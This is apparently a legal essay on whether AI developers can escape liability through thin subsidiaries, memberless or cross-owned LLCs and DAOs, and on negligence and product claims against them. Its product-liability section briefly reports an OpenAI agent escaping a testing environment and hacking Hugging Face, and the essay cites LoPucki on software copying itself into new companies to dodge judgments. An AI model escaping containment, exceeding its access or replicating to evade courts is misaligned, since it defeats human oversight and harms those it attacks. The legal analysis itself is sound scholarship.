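The evidence on AI companies is only by analogy. When Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, writes of AI's judgment-proof problem, the concern is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer has, however it is organized. But an AI business would be easy to divide. Suppose P splits its $500 million among three companies:

| Company | What it holds | What it does | What the stranger can take |
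|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Model weights and patents, $400 million | Licenses the model | Nothing |
| Computing company | Data centre contracts, $99.8 million | Supplies computing power | Nothing |
| Agent company | $200,000 and a licence | Runs the agent for customers | Up to $200,000 |

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. They are probably the most valuable thing P has. Under the assumptions in the table, the stranger has a claim only against the agent company. That company's licence adds little to what she can collect if the model company can cancel it and nobody else can use it.

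LoPucki cites a 1990 case in which a trucking business had separate companies to hire its drivers, own its trucks and own its real estate. The company that hired the drivers owed workers back pay, and a federal appeals court refused to make the other two pay it. The case was a labour dispute, and another court could treat an accident victim differently, but it shows that a split like P's can work.

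The AI version has a weakness that the trucking version doesn't. A company that only owns trucks has done nothing careless, but the model company may have built and tested the software that caused the harm, in which case the stranger could sue it for its own negligence. P could try to avoid this by employing the engineers in a fourth company and transferring each finished model to the model company. A reviewer should therefore find out who employs the developers, who owns the weights, which company signed the computing contracts, and whether the licence ends if the agent company gets into trouble.

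AI removes some of the obstacles to judgment-proofing that White and Schwarcz relied on. White argued that a company has to do a lot of business to cause a very large loss, which normally takes substantial assets. An AI agent company can do without most of those assets because it works through other people's computers. Schwarcz thought outsiders would hesitate to rent equipment to a company that might not pay, but a software supplier risks little because it can ask for payment in advance and cut off access when the money runs out. The agent company can therefore have few assets from the start, so it doesn't need to move them out through a sale that could be taxed or a large dividend that could be traced.

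### Cheap copies and many small companies

P could go further and give each copy of its agent a separate company, as some taxi owners did with their cabs. Suppose it runs a hundred copies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $10 million loss. One company with $20 million could pay for two accidents in full. If the accidents are independent, it would expect to pay about $9 million a year. If P keeps the same $20 million in the business but divides it equally among a hundred companies, each accident costs it only $200,000. Its expected payments fall to $200,000 a year, a saving of about $8.8 million.

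The saving has to cover the cost of running a hundred companies. Schwarcz notes that a group pays these costs continuously but benefits only when a claim arises. If each company needs $100,000 a year of human management and bookkeeping, the 99 extra companies cost $9.9 million a year and the plan loses money. If a copy of the agent can do that work for $2,000, they cost $198,000 and the plan is very profitable. LoPucki made a similar argument about computers and record-keeping. Schwarcz answered that computers can't reduce the legal liability that deters owners. His answer applies here too, because a court might still make P pay.

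Copies of the same model may also share the same flaws. If one flaw caused all hundred copies to fail at once, losses would total $1 billion, and $980 million would go unpaid whether P had one company or a hundred.

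## Whether an AI can run a company that no human owns

P owns all hundred of its agent companies, so a court willing to disregard their separate legal status can find P. P could try to prevent this by giving up ownership and leaving the agent in charge. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a 1986 thought experiment by the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen about a company that ends up this way. Personless Corporation, a widget maker, buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal position would hardly change, since it could still enforce its contracts and would still have to perform them. Software can now do much of the managing, but removing the owner is harder.

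### The shop that Luna runs

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, looks like a real example of a company that an AI runs and no human owns. An AI agent called Luna has run it since April 2026, choosing the stock, setting the prices and hiring the staff. The shop's website calls it the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and credits its slogan to "Luna, Owner".

Luna, an AI store manager, legally owns nothing. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs, the AI safety startup behind the shop, signed the three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and formally employs every worker. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal,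 and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asking "the Board" when it gets stuck.

A customer hurt in the shop could sue Andon Labs like any other shopkeeper. The $100,000 is only a budget, so it wouldn't cap her claim. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that the company's businesses have no human "decision-makers", but this describes who manages them, not who owns them. Businesses that use the company's next product would also have owners. *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?* (유, 2026) reports that Andon Labs opened a waiting list in November 2026 for business owners who want its AI to run their businesses.

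### An LLC whose last member leaves

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets the owner leave. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps. With P as the founder and S as the company, they are:

1. P forms S as an LLC and is its only member.
2. P has S adopt an operating agreement under which S will do whatever the agent decides.
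3. P transfers to S the agent's equipment and any intellectual property the agent needs.
4. P withdraws, and S has no members.

S is the legal person, and its operating agreement turns the agent's outputs into S's decisions, so the law never has to recognize the agent as a person. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. The software doesn't need to be intelligent; a simple set of rules for selling cloud storage would do. But it needs a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. P could solve this by putting a lawyer on retainer before it leaves.

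The first three steps are fairly ordinary. The fourth depends on the rules for dissolution, which is when a company starts closing down and paying its debts. Under New York's statute, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", except that, as Bayern and colleagues quote it, the company can go without members for "one hundred eighty days" or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Under a uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because it isn't on the act's list of mandatory dissolution rules. Virginia's statute, as of 2019, had no default time limit.

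On this reading, P could write a period of a thousand years into S's agreement. S is a Delaware company, and Delaware's LLC act allows 90 days after the last member leaves, or another period that the agreement sets, for a new member to join. But that period, like New York's exception, is meant to give someone time to find a replacement, and a court could well decide that a thousand years does not serve that purpose.

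### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has made the most detailed case against the memberless LLC. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view an LLC stops being one when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a separate section says when a memberless LLC survives. If the definition allows 180 days without members, it can't set the maximum period. Bayern seems right about the definition, but this doesn't establish that the period can be endless, which P requires.

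Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run an LLC. Bayern points out that the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that isn't manager-managed, so even an LLC with nobody in it falls into one of the two categories. Scherer takes New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as another sign of what legislators intended. Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies for decades under statutes with similar wording.

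A broader objection underlies these points, which is that a company with no people is too absurd for a court to accept. Bayern answers that several states already allow "shelf" LLCs, which are formed without members and kept until someone needs them, but concedes that these differ from a company run by software. The difference is important because S would be operating after its last owner had left, whereas a shelf company is still waiting for an owner.

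Bayern's better argument is that by the time anyone discovers a company with no human owner, its transactions may be hard to undo. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. A court would have no obvious remedy. It could hardly return the house to the seller and let the seller keep the money too, and the neighbours may have no legal right to complain. In the same eight months, an online business run this way could have completed millions of transactions that nobody wants to reverse.

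This works well for a harmless homeowner but less well for S after the accident. The court would see a structure that P designed before leaving and an injured stranger with a $10 million judgment, so it would have a much stronger reason to read the statute narrowly.

Winning that argument might not get her much money. Bayern notes that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while it winds up its affairs, which can take years, and that the agent might run the winding up. S would still have only $200,000. Dissolution would help mainly if it led a court to appoint someone who could investigate where S's money went.

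German lawyers have argued about the same problem since 1915, calling it the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company". A GmbH is the German limited liability company, and it can lose its only member if, for example, it inherits that member's shares. Bayern and colleagues report that some writers think such a company can last forever, while others think any act that creates one is void. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One argument for this view is that a company without members has no body that can make decisions, though this is weaker now that software might fill that role. But the most natural reading of the American grace periods is also that a company without members can exist only temporarily.

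### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's other construction avoids the dissolution rule. P forms S and a sister company, T, and gives both an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the agent's decisions. S admits T as a member, T admits S, and P then leaves both. Each company is now the other's only member, so neither is memberless.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that the memberless LLC works but accepts that S and T can own each other. Corporation statutes usually stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, because directors could use those votes to keep themselves in power. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Bayern adds that S and T never need to vote, since their operating agreements already specify who decides.

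P could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, and whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them accept a further payment to always vote no, so at most 980 can approve a change and the agent stays in charge. Four friends of the project could achieve much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. A claimant could at least question these people, although limited liability would protect their savings.

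Finally, because an operating agreement is a private document, P could falsely tell anyone who asked that S has a member. This would be fraud, but it would make a ban hard to enforce.

The cross-owned pair fits the words of the statutes better than the memberless LLC does. A court could still treat it as a sham, since neither company has an owner apart from the other. No court seems to have ruled on either structure. Bayern thinks one willing state would be enough, because other states apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal affairs. Delaware's 2026 draft bill would forbid both structures for the AI-managed companies it creates.

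### What the founder gives up

When P leaves, it loses its right as an owner to S's profits, but it can still collect its licence fee, which takes nearly all of S's profit. LoPucki lists income and protection from liability among the reasons someone might launch such a company. The company could send spare cash to its founder, and the founder could avoid liability by giving the software a general goal, such as maximizing financial returns, and giving up control at launch.

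LoPucki counts a company as an algorithmic entity only if no human can still modify the algorithm. This is a practical problem for the plan, because a software supplier normally updates its product and can cut off a customer. If P keeps those powers, it still has considerable control over S, even though S has no owner, and P may be liable for how it used that control. Luna also depends on an outside supplier, since it runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

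To be independent, S would need its own copy of a model and enough money to keep renting computers. Models with downloadable weights make that possible. But P would then be collecting a large fee for software it no longer maintains, and the fee would look like a disguised dividend. P would find it difficult to keep collecting the money and still convincingly claim to be separate from the agent.

### LoPucki's case that regulation will fail

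Bayern sees little extra danger in ownerless companies, because a human owner can already let software make every decision. LoPucki disagrees, arguing that a human controller would usually stop short of complete ruthlessness, that the state can threaten a human with prison, and that software can copy itself into a new company within hours. The copying is the most worrying for someone trying to collect a judgment, because a court that seizes one copy's assets has no automatic claim on those of the others, and there may be no common owner to link them.

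Some of LoPucki's four claims about the law have held up better than others. The claims are that software can lawfully control most kinds of company, that governments cannot see who controls the companies they register, that companies can easily move to another legal system, and that competition between governments prevents reform.

**Control by software.** Under Delaware law, a board of directors manages a corporation unless the statute or the corporation's certificate provides otherwise. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that names an LLC as manager in place of a board. Delaware accepted the filing, but that is only weak evidence of what a judge would do, because the filing office doesn't decide whether every clause is valid. LoPucki finds similar routes through the model corporation statute that many states use, and through partnerships whose partners are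 shell companies.

The claim is weaker abroad. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions, including Germany, China, India and the Cayman Islands. None allowed a company without members, but all let another company be the owner. LoPucki seems to be right about Germany, where companies routinely own GmbH subsidiaries, although Bayern and colleagues say that a GmbH's sole member must be human. Five jurisdictions required the owning company to appoint a human to act for it. The Cayman Islands LLC was the most open to control by software and the Swiss LLC the least, because its human managing director has duties that nobody can take away.

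LoPucki thinks software could get around most of these requirements by hiring nominee directors, people who agree to do as they are told. Newspaper reporters found two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. But LoPucki acknowledges that almost every legal system forbids directors from simply obeying a shareholder. A company that needs a nominee director therefore isn't lawfully under the sole control of software, even if the director never refuses an instruction. It also has at least one person whom a court can summon.

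**Hidden controllers.** When LoPucki wrote, most American states didn't ask who owned a new company, and a federal bill to require disclosure had been stuck in Congress for nine years. In 2021 Congress passed a version of it, the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury which humans owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the claim is largely true again for a Delaware company like S.

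Banks are a bigger obstacle, because since 2018 a federal rule has required them to identify a human who controls a company when it opens an account. S could keep its money in cryptocurrency instead, but its landlord, customers and suppliers might object. It could also name a nominee, but it would risk making a false statement to a bank.

A company can form in one place, do business in another, and remain under the company law of the place where it formed. Governments earn fees from the companies that form under their law. According to LoPucki, Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from companies' fees and taxes in 2005, and some jurisdictions let people form a company within an hour or for as little as $70. LoPucki argues that these governments compete by regulating less, so a company that opposes a new rule can move to another jurisdiction.

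In one of LoPucki's examples, ten jurisdictions each have a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a program has a company in each, on average one would survive. The chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent if the jurisdictions decide independently, and could be much lower if they act together. Competition between governments is therefore a serious problem for any single state that wants to ban ownerless companies, but it doesn't make a joint ban impossible.

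Moving S's registration also changes less than LoPucki's argument suggests. It changes the law on who may own and run S, but generally not the law on whether S owes the stranger damages, which depends mainly on where and how she was hurt. It doesn't move S's servers or customers either. A state that can't control where S is registered can still set conditions for doing business with its residents, and those conditions are harder to escape than rules about a company's form.

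### What courts did when nobody claimed to be responsible

Courts haven't had to decide how to treat a memberless LLC, but they have dealt with organizations that claimed to have no one in charge. Some of these were decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that use blockchain software to carry out their rules and manage their funds. Token holders can usually vote on what a DAO does. Many DAOs never registered as companies.

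The clearest attempt to use this structure to avoid a regulator came from bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control of the software to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator for this kind of trading, said the founders had hoped to make the business "enforcement-proof". In September 2022 the company and both founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000, and on the same day the CFTC sued the DAO in federal court in San Francisco.

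The first dispute in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* was over how to deliver legal papers to an organization with no office or officers. The CFTC had delivered them through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In December 2022 Judge William Orrick ruled that this was sufficient and that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without registering. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and it lost by default in June 2023. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading, and ordered its website shut down.

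The judgment against the DAO undercut the idea that software can't be sued, but only to a limited extent. No one contested the CFTC's account of the facts, and the judgment was against the DAO, not each token holder. A penalty also goes to the government rather than compensating the people harmed.

*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* involved the same organization under its earlier name. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of the DAO's developers with a phishing email and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. A group of users who had lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego ruled that the facts they alleged, if true, would make the DAO a general partnership and the holders of its voting tokens partners. The court let negligence claims proceed against the founders and two investment firms that allegedly held tokens.

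Judge Vince Chhabria reached a similar result in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* in November 2024. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency and earns rewards on it. Andrew Samuels bought Lido tokens on an exchange, lost money, and claimed the DAO had sold the tokens without registering them as securities. Chhabria ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. He kept three large investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, in the case because they had allegedly helped run Lido. He dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't alleged enough about its involvement.

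| Case | Stage | Amount | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | Default judgment, June 2023 | $643,542 penalty | The DAO |
| *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* | Motion to dismiss, March 2023 | About $1.7 million claimed | Founders and investors alleged to hold voting tokens |
| *Samuels v. Lido DAO* | Motion to dismiss, November 2024 | No damages set | Investors alleged to have helped run the DAO |

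In the two partnership cases, the courts had to assume that the complaints were true, so neither court decided that any investor was a partner or owed anything. The rulings also leave some doubt about who would count as a partner. *Sarcuni* relied on investors holding tokens that carried votes, while *Lido* gave more weight to whether they took part in the business. Someone who bought a few tokens and never voted would probably be less likely to count as a partner under the *Lido* approach.

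### Why a partnership is worse for its members

In most American states, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners have formed a partnership, whether or not they intended to. They don't have to file anything, and they don't get limited liability.

Suppose a hundred people run the agent through an unregistered DAO that has $200,000, and the agent causes the stranger's $10 million loss. If the DAO were an LLC, she could normally collect only the $200,000. If it is a general partnership, each partner is liable for all of the remaining $9.8 million. She usually has to seek the partnership's own money first, but she can then collect the rest from the richest partner. That partner can ask the other 99 for their shares, about $98,000 each if they split the loss equally, but bears the risk that they can't pay or can't be found.

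If founders skip registering a DAO to avoid having a responsible owner, an injured person may therefore be able to sue many owners, but this helps her only if she can identify them. A token holder may appear on the blockchain only as a string of characters, which is probably why the claimants in both partnership cases named founders and well-known investment firms.

The cases are little help against S, because a partnership needs at least two co-owners and P set up S alone. S also has a certificate from Delaware, while the DAOs had not registered any entity. An organizer who wants to protect its members can avoid the *Sarcuni* problem by filing a form and paying a modest fee. If a court refused to recognize S after P left, it might decide that P had never really stopped being the owner, but it would need other authority for that decision.

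### DAO statutes

Reyes noted in 2021 that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run on code. Wyoming passed the best-known of these laws that year. It lets a DAO register as an LLC, which gives its members limited liability. The DAO must publicly state that it is a DAO and identify the smart contracts (blockchain programs) that help manage it. The 2021 law allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", but only if its smart contracts could be updated. A DAO that takes no action for a year must dissolve.

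The Wyoming law changes who can manage a company more than who can own one. The state's ordinary LLC statute fills any gaps in it, and that statute follows the uniform act's rule on dissolving a company after 90 days without members. A DAO whose last member leaves would face the same argument over dissolution as S. In 2024 Wyoming added a separate legal form for nonprofit groups with at least 100 members, which also protects members from the group's debts.

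The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country that has long registered foreign-owned ships and companies, passed its own DAO act in 2022. The act lets both for-profit and nonprofit DAOs register as LLCs, and it too allows management by algorithm. But a DAO must have a local representative, and anyone with a large share of the voting power must prove their identity. These requirements are some evidence against LoPucki's prediction that competing governments will end up asking for nothing, since the Marshall Islands is a small country that sells registrations to crypto businesses.

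Neither place requires a DAO to hold capital or insurance that matches the harm it could do. If the users in *Sarcuni* had been dealing with a Wyoming DAO LLC, they could still have sued the DAO and anyone who had personally been careless, but they could not have successfully argued that investors owed them money simply for being partners.

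## Whom an injured person can sue besides the AI company

Limited liability protects owners from a company's debts, but not from claims over their own wrongs. If P carelessly built the agent that caused the stranger's $10 million loss, P owes her damages whether or not it owns S. A lawyer who found only $200,000 in S would therefore look for something that P, or a person working for P, did wrong. Asking a court to make P pay because it owns S is a separate claim that is usually harder to win.

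### Negligence by the company that built the agent

The stranger would probably start with negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. She would have to prove that P owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss.

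P's contracts protect it less than they seem to. Software companies usually disclaim liability in their terms of service, and the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes these disclaimers as part of software's "liability wall". But the stranger never agreed to P's terms, and a reader of the newsletter made the same point about injured third parties in general. S did agree to them and may also have promised to reimburse P for any damages, but that promise is worth at most $200,000.

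The kind of loss matters much more. If the agent was running industrial equipment and burned down the stranger's warehouse, P ordinarily owed her a duty of care. If the agent tricked her into sending $10 million to the wrong account, she suffered a pure economic loss, meaning she lost money without any injury or property damage, and courts rarely recognize a duty to protect strangers from such losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit, and the court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence.

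Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole" and proposes requiring developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Courts would have to adopt that rule before an injured stranger could rely on it.

Suppose the warehouse burned down. P skipped a $50,000 test that would have prevented $90,000 of expected harm, which is good evidence of carelessness. P could answer that testing was S's job, or that the industry has no settled standard for testing. The stranger may not need to explain how the model works. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan wants a similar rule for AI models, which would let someone who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned reach a jury without more evidence of carelessness.

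The injured person also has to show that the missing test would have prevented her accident, and the ordinary standard is "more likely than not". The test cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so it would have prevented nine in ten accidents, and probably hers. If a $20,000 test cut the chance only to 0.6 percent, P would still be careless not to run it, because it would prevent $40,000 of expected harm. But she would lose, because that test would have prevented only four in ten accidents.

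Courts sometimes relax that standard. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

This claim goes straight to P's $500 million, and it is probably her best one.

### When someone else misused or changed the model

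P has a better defence if someone else's misconduct led to the fire. Courts don't usually hold sellers of ordinary goods liable for what customers do with those goods. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check driving licences. Courts are stricter about very dangerous things. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard it against theft and criminal misuse. How a court would treat an AI model probably depends on what the model can do.

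Customers can also retrain a model badly. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and thinks the university should pay for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Blaming the customer's carelessness would help an ordinary supplier more than it would help P, because P owns S and knows how S works.

Open release makes the stranger's case harder. Once P publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and P can no longer monitor its use or fix it. Even if P was careless in publishing it, the stranger would have to prove that the model involved was P's. If P had kept the model on its own servers, P would probably have logs of who used it. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release.

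### Product liability

If the agent counts as a product, the stranger may be able to recover without proving that P was careless. She would have to show that P supplied the agent commercially, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the fire. To decide whether a product's design is defective, many American courts weigh its risks against its benefits, much as they do in negligence cases. California's version of this test is easier for plaintiffs, because once she proves that the design caused her harm, P has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

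Courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2023, a California state court ruled that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against the companies continue. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide.

Product liability also covers only sales and similar transactions, such as leases. P licenses the agent to S for a fee, which is enough like a lease that the claim could succeed. The claim would fail if P had kept the agent for its own use. A letter from several states, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), describes such a case, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had not sold that agent to anyone, so Hugging Face would probably need a different kind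 of claim.

Bystanders can bring product claims, but courts may judge a product's safety by what its customers would expect. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer maker because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Product claims also generally exclude pure economic loss.

The claim's main advantage is that an injured person can bring it against whichever companies in a corporate group made or distributed the product. If P moved its model into a separate company with $400 million, that company would still have supplied the product, and the stranger could sue it.

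### What the parent did at its subsidiary

*United States v. Bestfoods* concerned pollution at a Michigan chemical plant once owned by a subsidiary of CPC International. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that CPC could be liable for the subsidiary's acts only if a court pierced the corporate veil, but that CPC would be liable for its own acts if it had operated the plant itself.

Owning the subsidiary, choosing its board and sharing managers with it did not prove that CPC ran the plant. Courts presume that people with jobs at both companies act for the subsidiary when they do its work. The more useful evidence was that a CPC employee with no job at the subsidiary had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether this made CPC an operator.

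The decision interprets a pollution statute, so it would not by itself make P liable for a fire. But the Court relied on a general principle that shareholders are responsible for harm their own activity causes. A reviewer should therefore look at who controls the agent as well as who controls S. If an engineer employed only by P switched off the rule that makes the agent stop for human approval, that was P's act. If the engineer was also S's technical director, P could argue that the engineer was acting for S. Access logs and employment contracts may settle which company the engineer was acting for.

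A bad side effect of this rule is that P can reduce its legal risk by keeping its engineers away from S, even if they are the most likely to notice a problem.

### Liability for an agent's acts

An injured person could try to hold the AI company's parent liable, as an employer is for its employees, by arguing that the AI company was the parent's agent. She wouldn't have to prove that the parent was careless, but she would have to prove that the AI company acted on the parent's behalf and under its control, which ownership alone does not establish.

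*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a related case, *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2024, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The argument against P would be strongest if S served P's customers in P's name, and weak if S ran its own business.

Some scholars would treat the software like an employee. This would help victims of pure economic loss, because an employer can owe damages for an employee's fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks it would also produce strange results. For example, if a model misidentifies a poisonous mushroom as safe because its developer gave it a bad database, a court might decide that the model had been careful. The developer would then escape this kind of liability despite having caused the mistake. In the running example, the rule might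 make only S liable, because S put the agent to work.

A Canadian tribunal decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that a company can't avoid liability by claiming that its software is responsible for itself. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, but the airline then refused the discount. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) recounts how Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" and lost. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada was the company that used the chatbot, which is S's role in the running example.

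### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has banned Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the law mainly prevents a future problem. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes the law as a partial answer to companies run by software.

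The law covers both P and S, but it doesn't make either automatically liable. The stranger must prove negligence or some other claim, including that the defendant's conduct caused her loss. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, though business groups had worried that the bill would keep out all evidence about what an AI system did. P could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of fire, or that S caused it by giving the agent the wrong permissions.

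Blaming S is useful to P because S can't pay. Suppose a jury finds S 70 percent at fault and P 30 percent. In a state where defendants pay only their own shares, P would owe $3 million, S would contribute its $200,000, and $6.8 million would go unpaid. In California, P could have to pay the whole $10 million, because defendants there are jointly liable for economic damages, which include property damage. Each defendant still owes only its own share for harms such as pain and suffering.

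### Giving the agent to a company that can't use it safely

Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. The stranger would have to prove that S was unfit to run the agent and that P knew or should have known this, but she would not have to find a defect in the agent. P set S up and presumably knows whether anyone there checks the agent's work, whereas an ordinary supplier could say that it knew little about its customer.

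P's knowledge that S is poor probably wouldn't be enough. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a federal appeals court predicted that New Jersey would hold a property developer liable for hiring a contractor that couldn't pay for the injuries it caused. A New Jersey appeals court later declined to follow that prediction. The stranger would have a stronger case with evidence that S lacked the staff or skill to use the agent safely.

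She could also claim negligent supervision if P had taken on monitoring the agent and did it badly. Parent companies do not generally have a duty to supervise their subsidiaries, so she would need evidence that P had taken on that role, such as a monitoring contract or P's own alert system.

### Officers and engineers

Officers who direct a tort are personally liable for it, as are the employees who commit it, but officers are not liable merely because they hold a senior position. The injured person would have to show that a particular officer took part, for example by cancelling a test despite a warning.

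The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, makes this kind of allegation. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the complaint, the family claims that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

A claim against an individual may not bring in much money, because few engineers have $10 million. Such a claim is more useful if P has promised to cover its employees' legal liabilities or has bought insurance for them. If the agent makes every decision at S, the stranger would have to look for the people at P who set it up.

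### Whom plaintiffs sue in practice

Plaintiffs in current AI cases often sue everyone with money who may have been involved. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint names both OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., and OpenAI Group PBC. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that the state accuses the company of hiding serious risks from users. California filed a suit, *People v. OpenAI Foundation*, in November, after the Hugging Face attack. According to Blycha and colleagues, that suit accuses OpenAI of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

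Private plaintiffs also sue companies other than the one that runs the chatbot. In a case about a man who killed his mother, the complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of an OpenAI model knowing that safety testing had been cut short. In *Garcia*, the judge let claims against Google continue alongside those against Character Technologies, the much smaller company that runs the chatbot. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones.

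Of these cases, *Garcia* is the most similar to the stranger's, because it involved a small company with a rich technology partner. But a settlement doesn't establish that Google was liable, and an allegation in a new complaint establishes even less.

### Suing in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release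 when deciding whether it is defective.

The directive gives victims someone to sue in Europe when the maker is elsewhere. If P is American, an injured person in Munich could claim against the company that imported the product or against P's authorized representative in the EU. A contract can't exclude this liability. But an importer could have as few assets as S, and the directive doesn't require it to carry insurance. Member states may set up compensation schemes for when the liable companies are insolvent, but don't have to.

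Only individuals can claim, and only for injuries, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data, so the stranger's warehouse would not be covered. For other losses, victims need national law, which varies. Germany's basic negligence rule protects health and property but doesn't cover purely financial losses, while France's covers any kind of damage. Member states can also differ on whether a maker is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, which could matter for unpredictable AI behaviour.

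In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier by helping victims obtain evidence and presuming causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Negligence or strict liability for developers

Many legal scholars think AI developers should be strictly liable. Ramakrishnan disagrees, mainly because developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model is so good at teaching programming that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might also make the model less helpful to honest students.

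Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, suggests subsidizing the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave the developer with a reason to refuse a particular useful request, and that the government could hardly subsidize each useful answer. This reply seems right for misuse but less persuasive when a model malfunctions during ordinary use.

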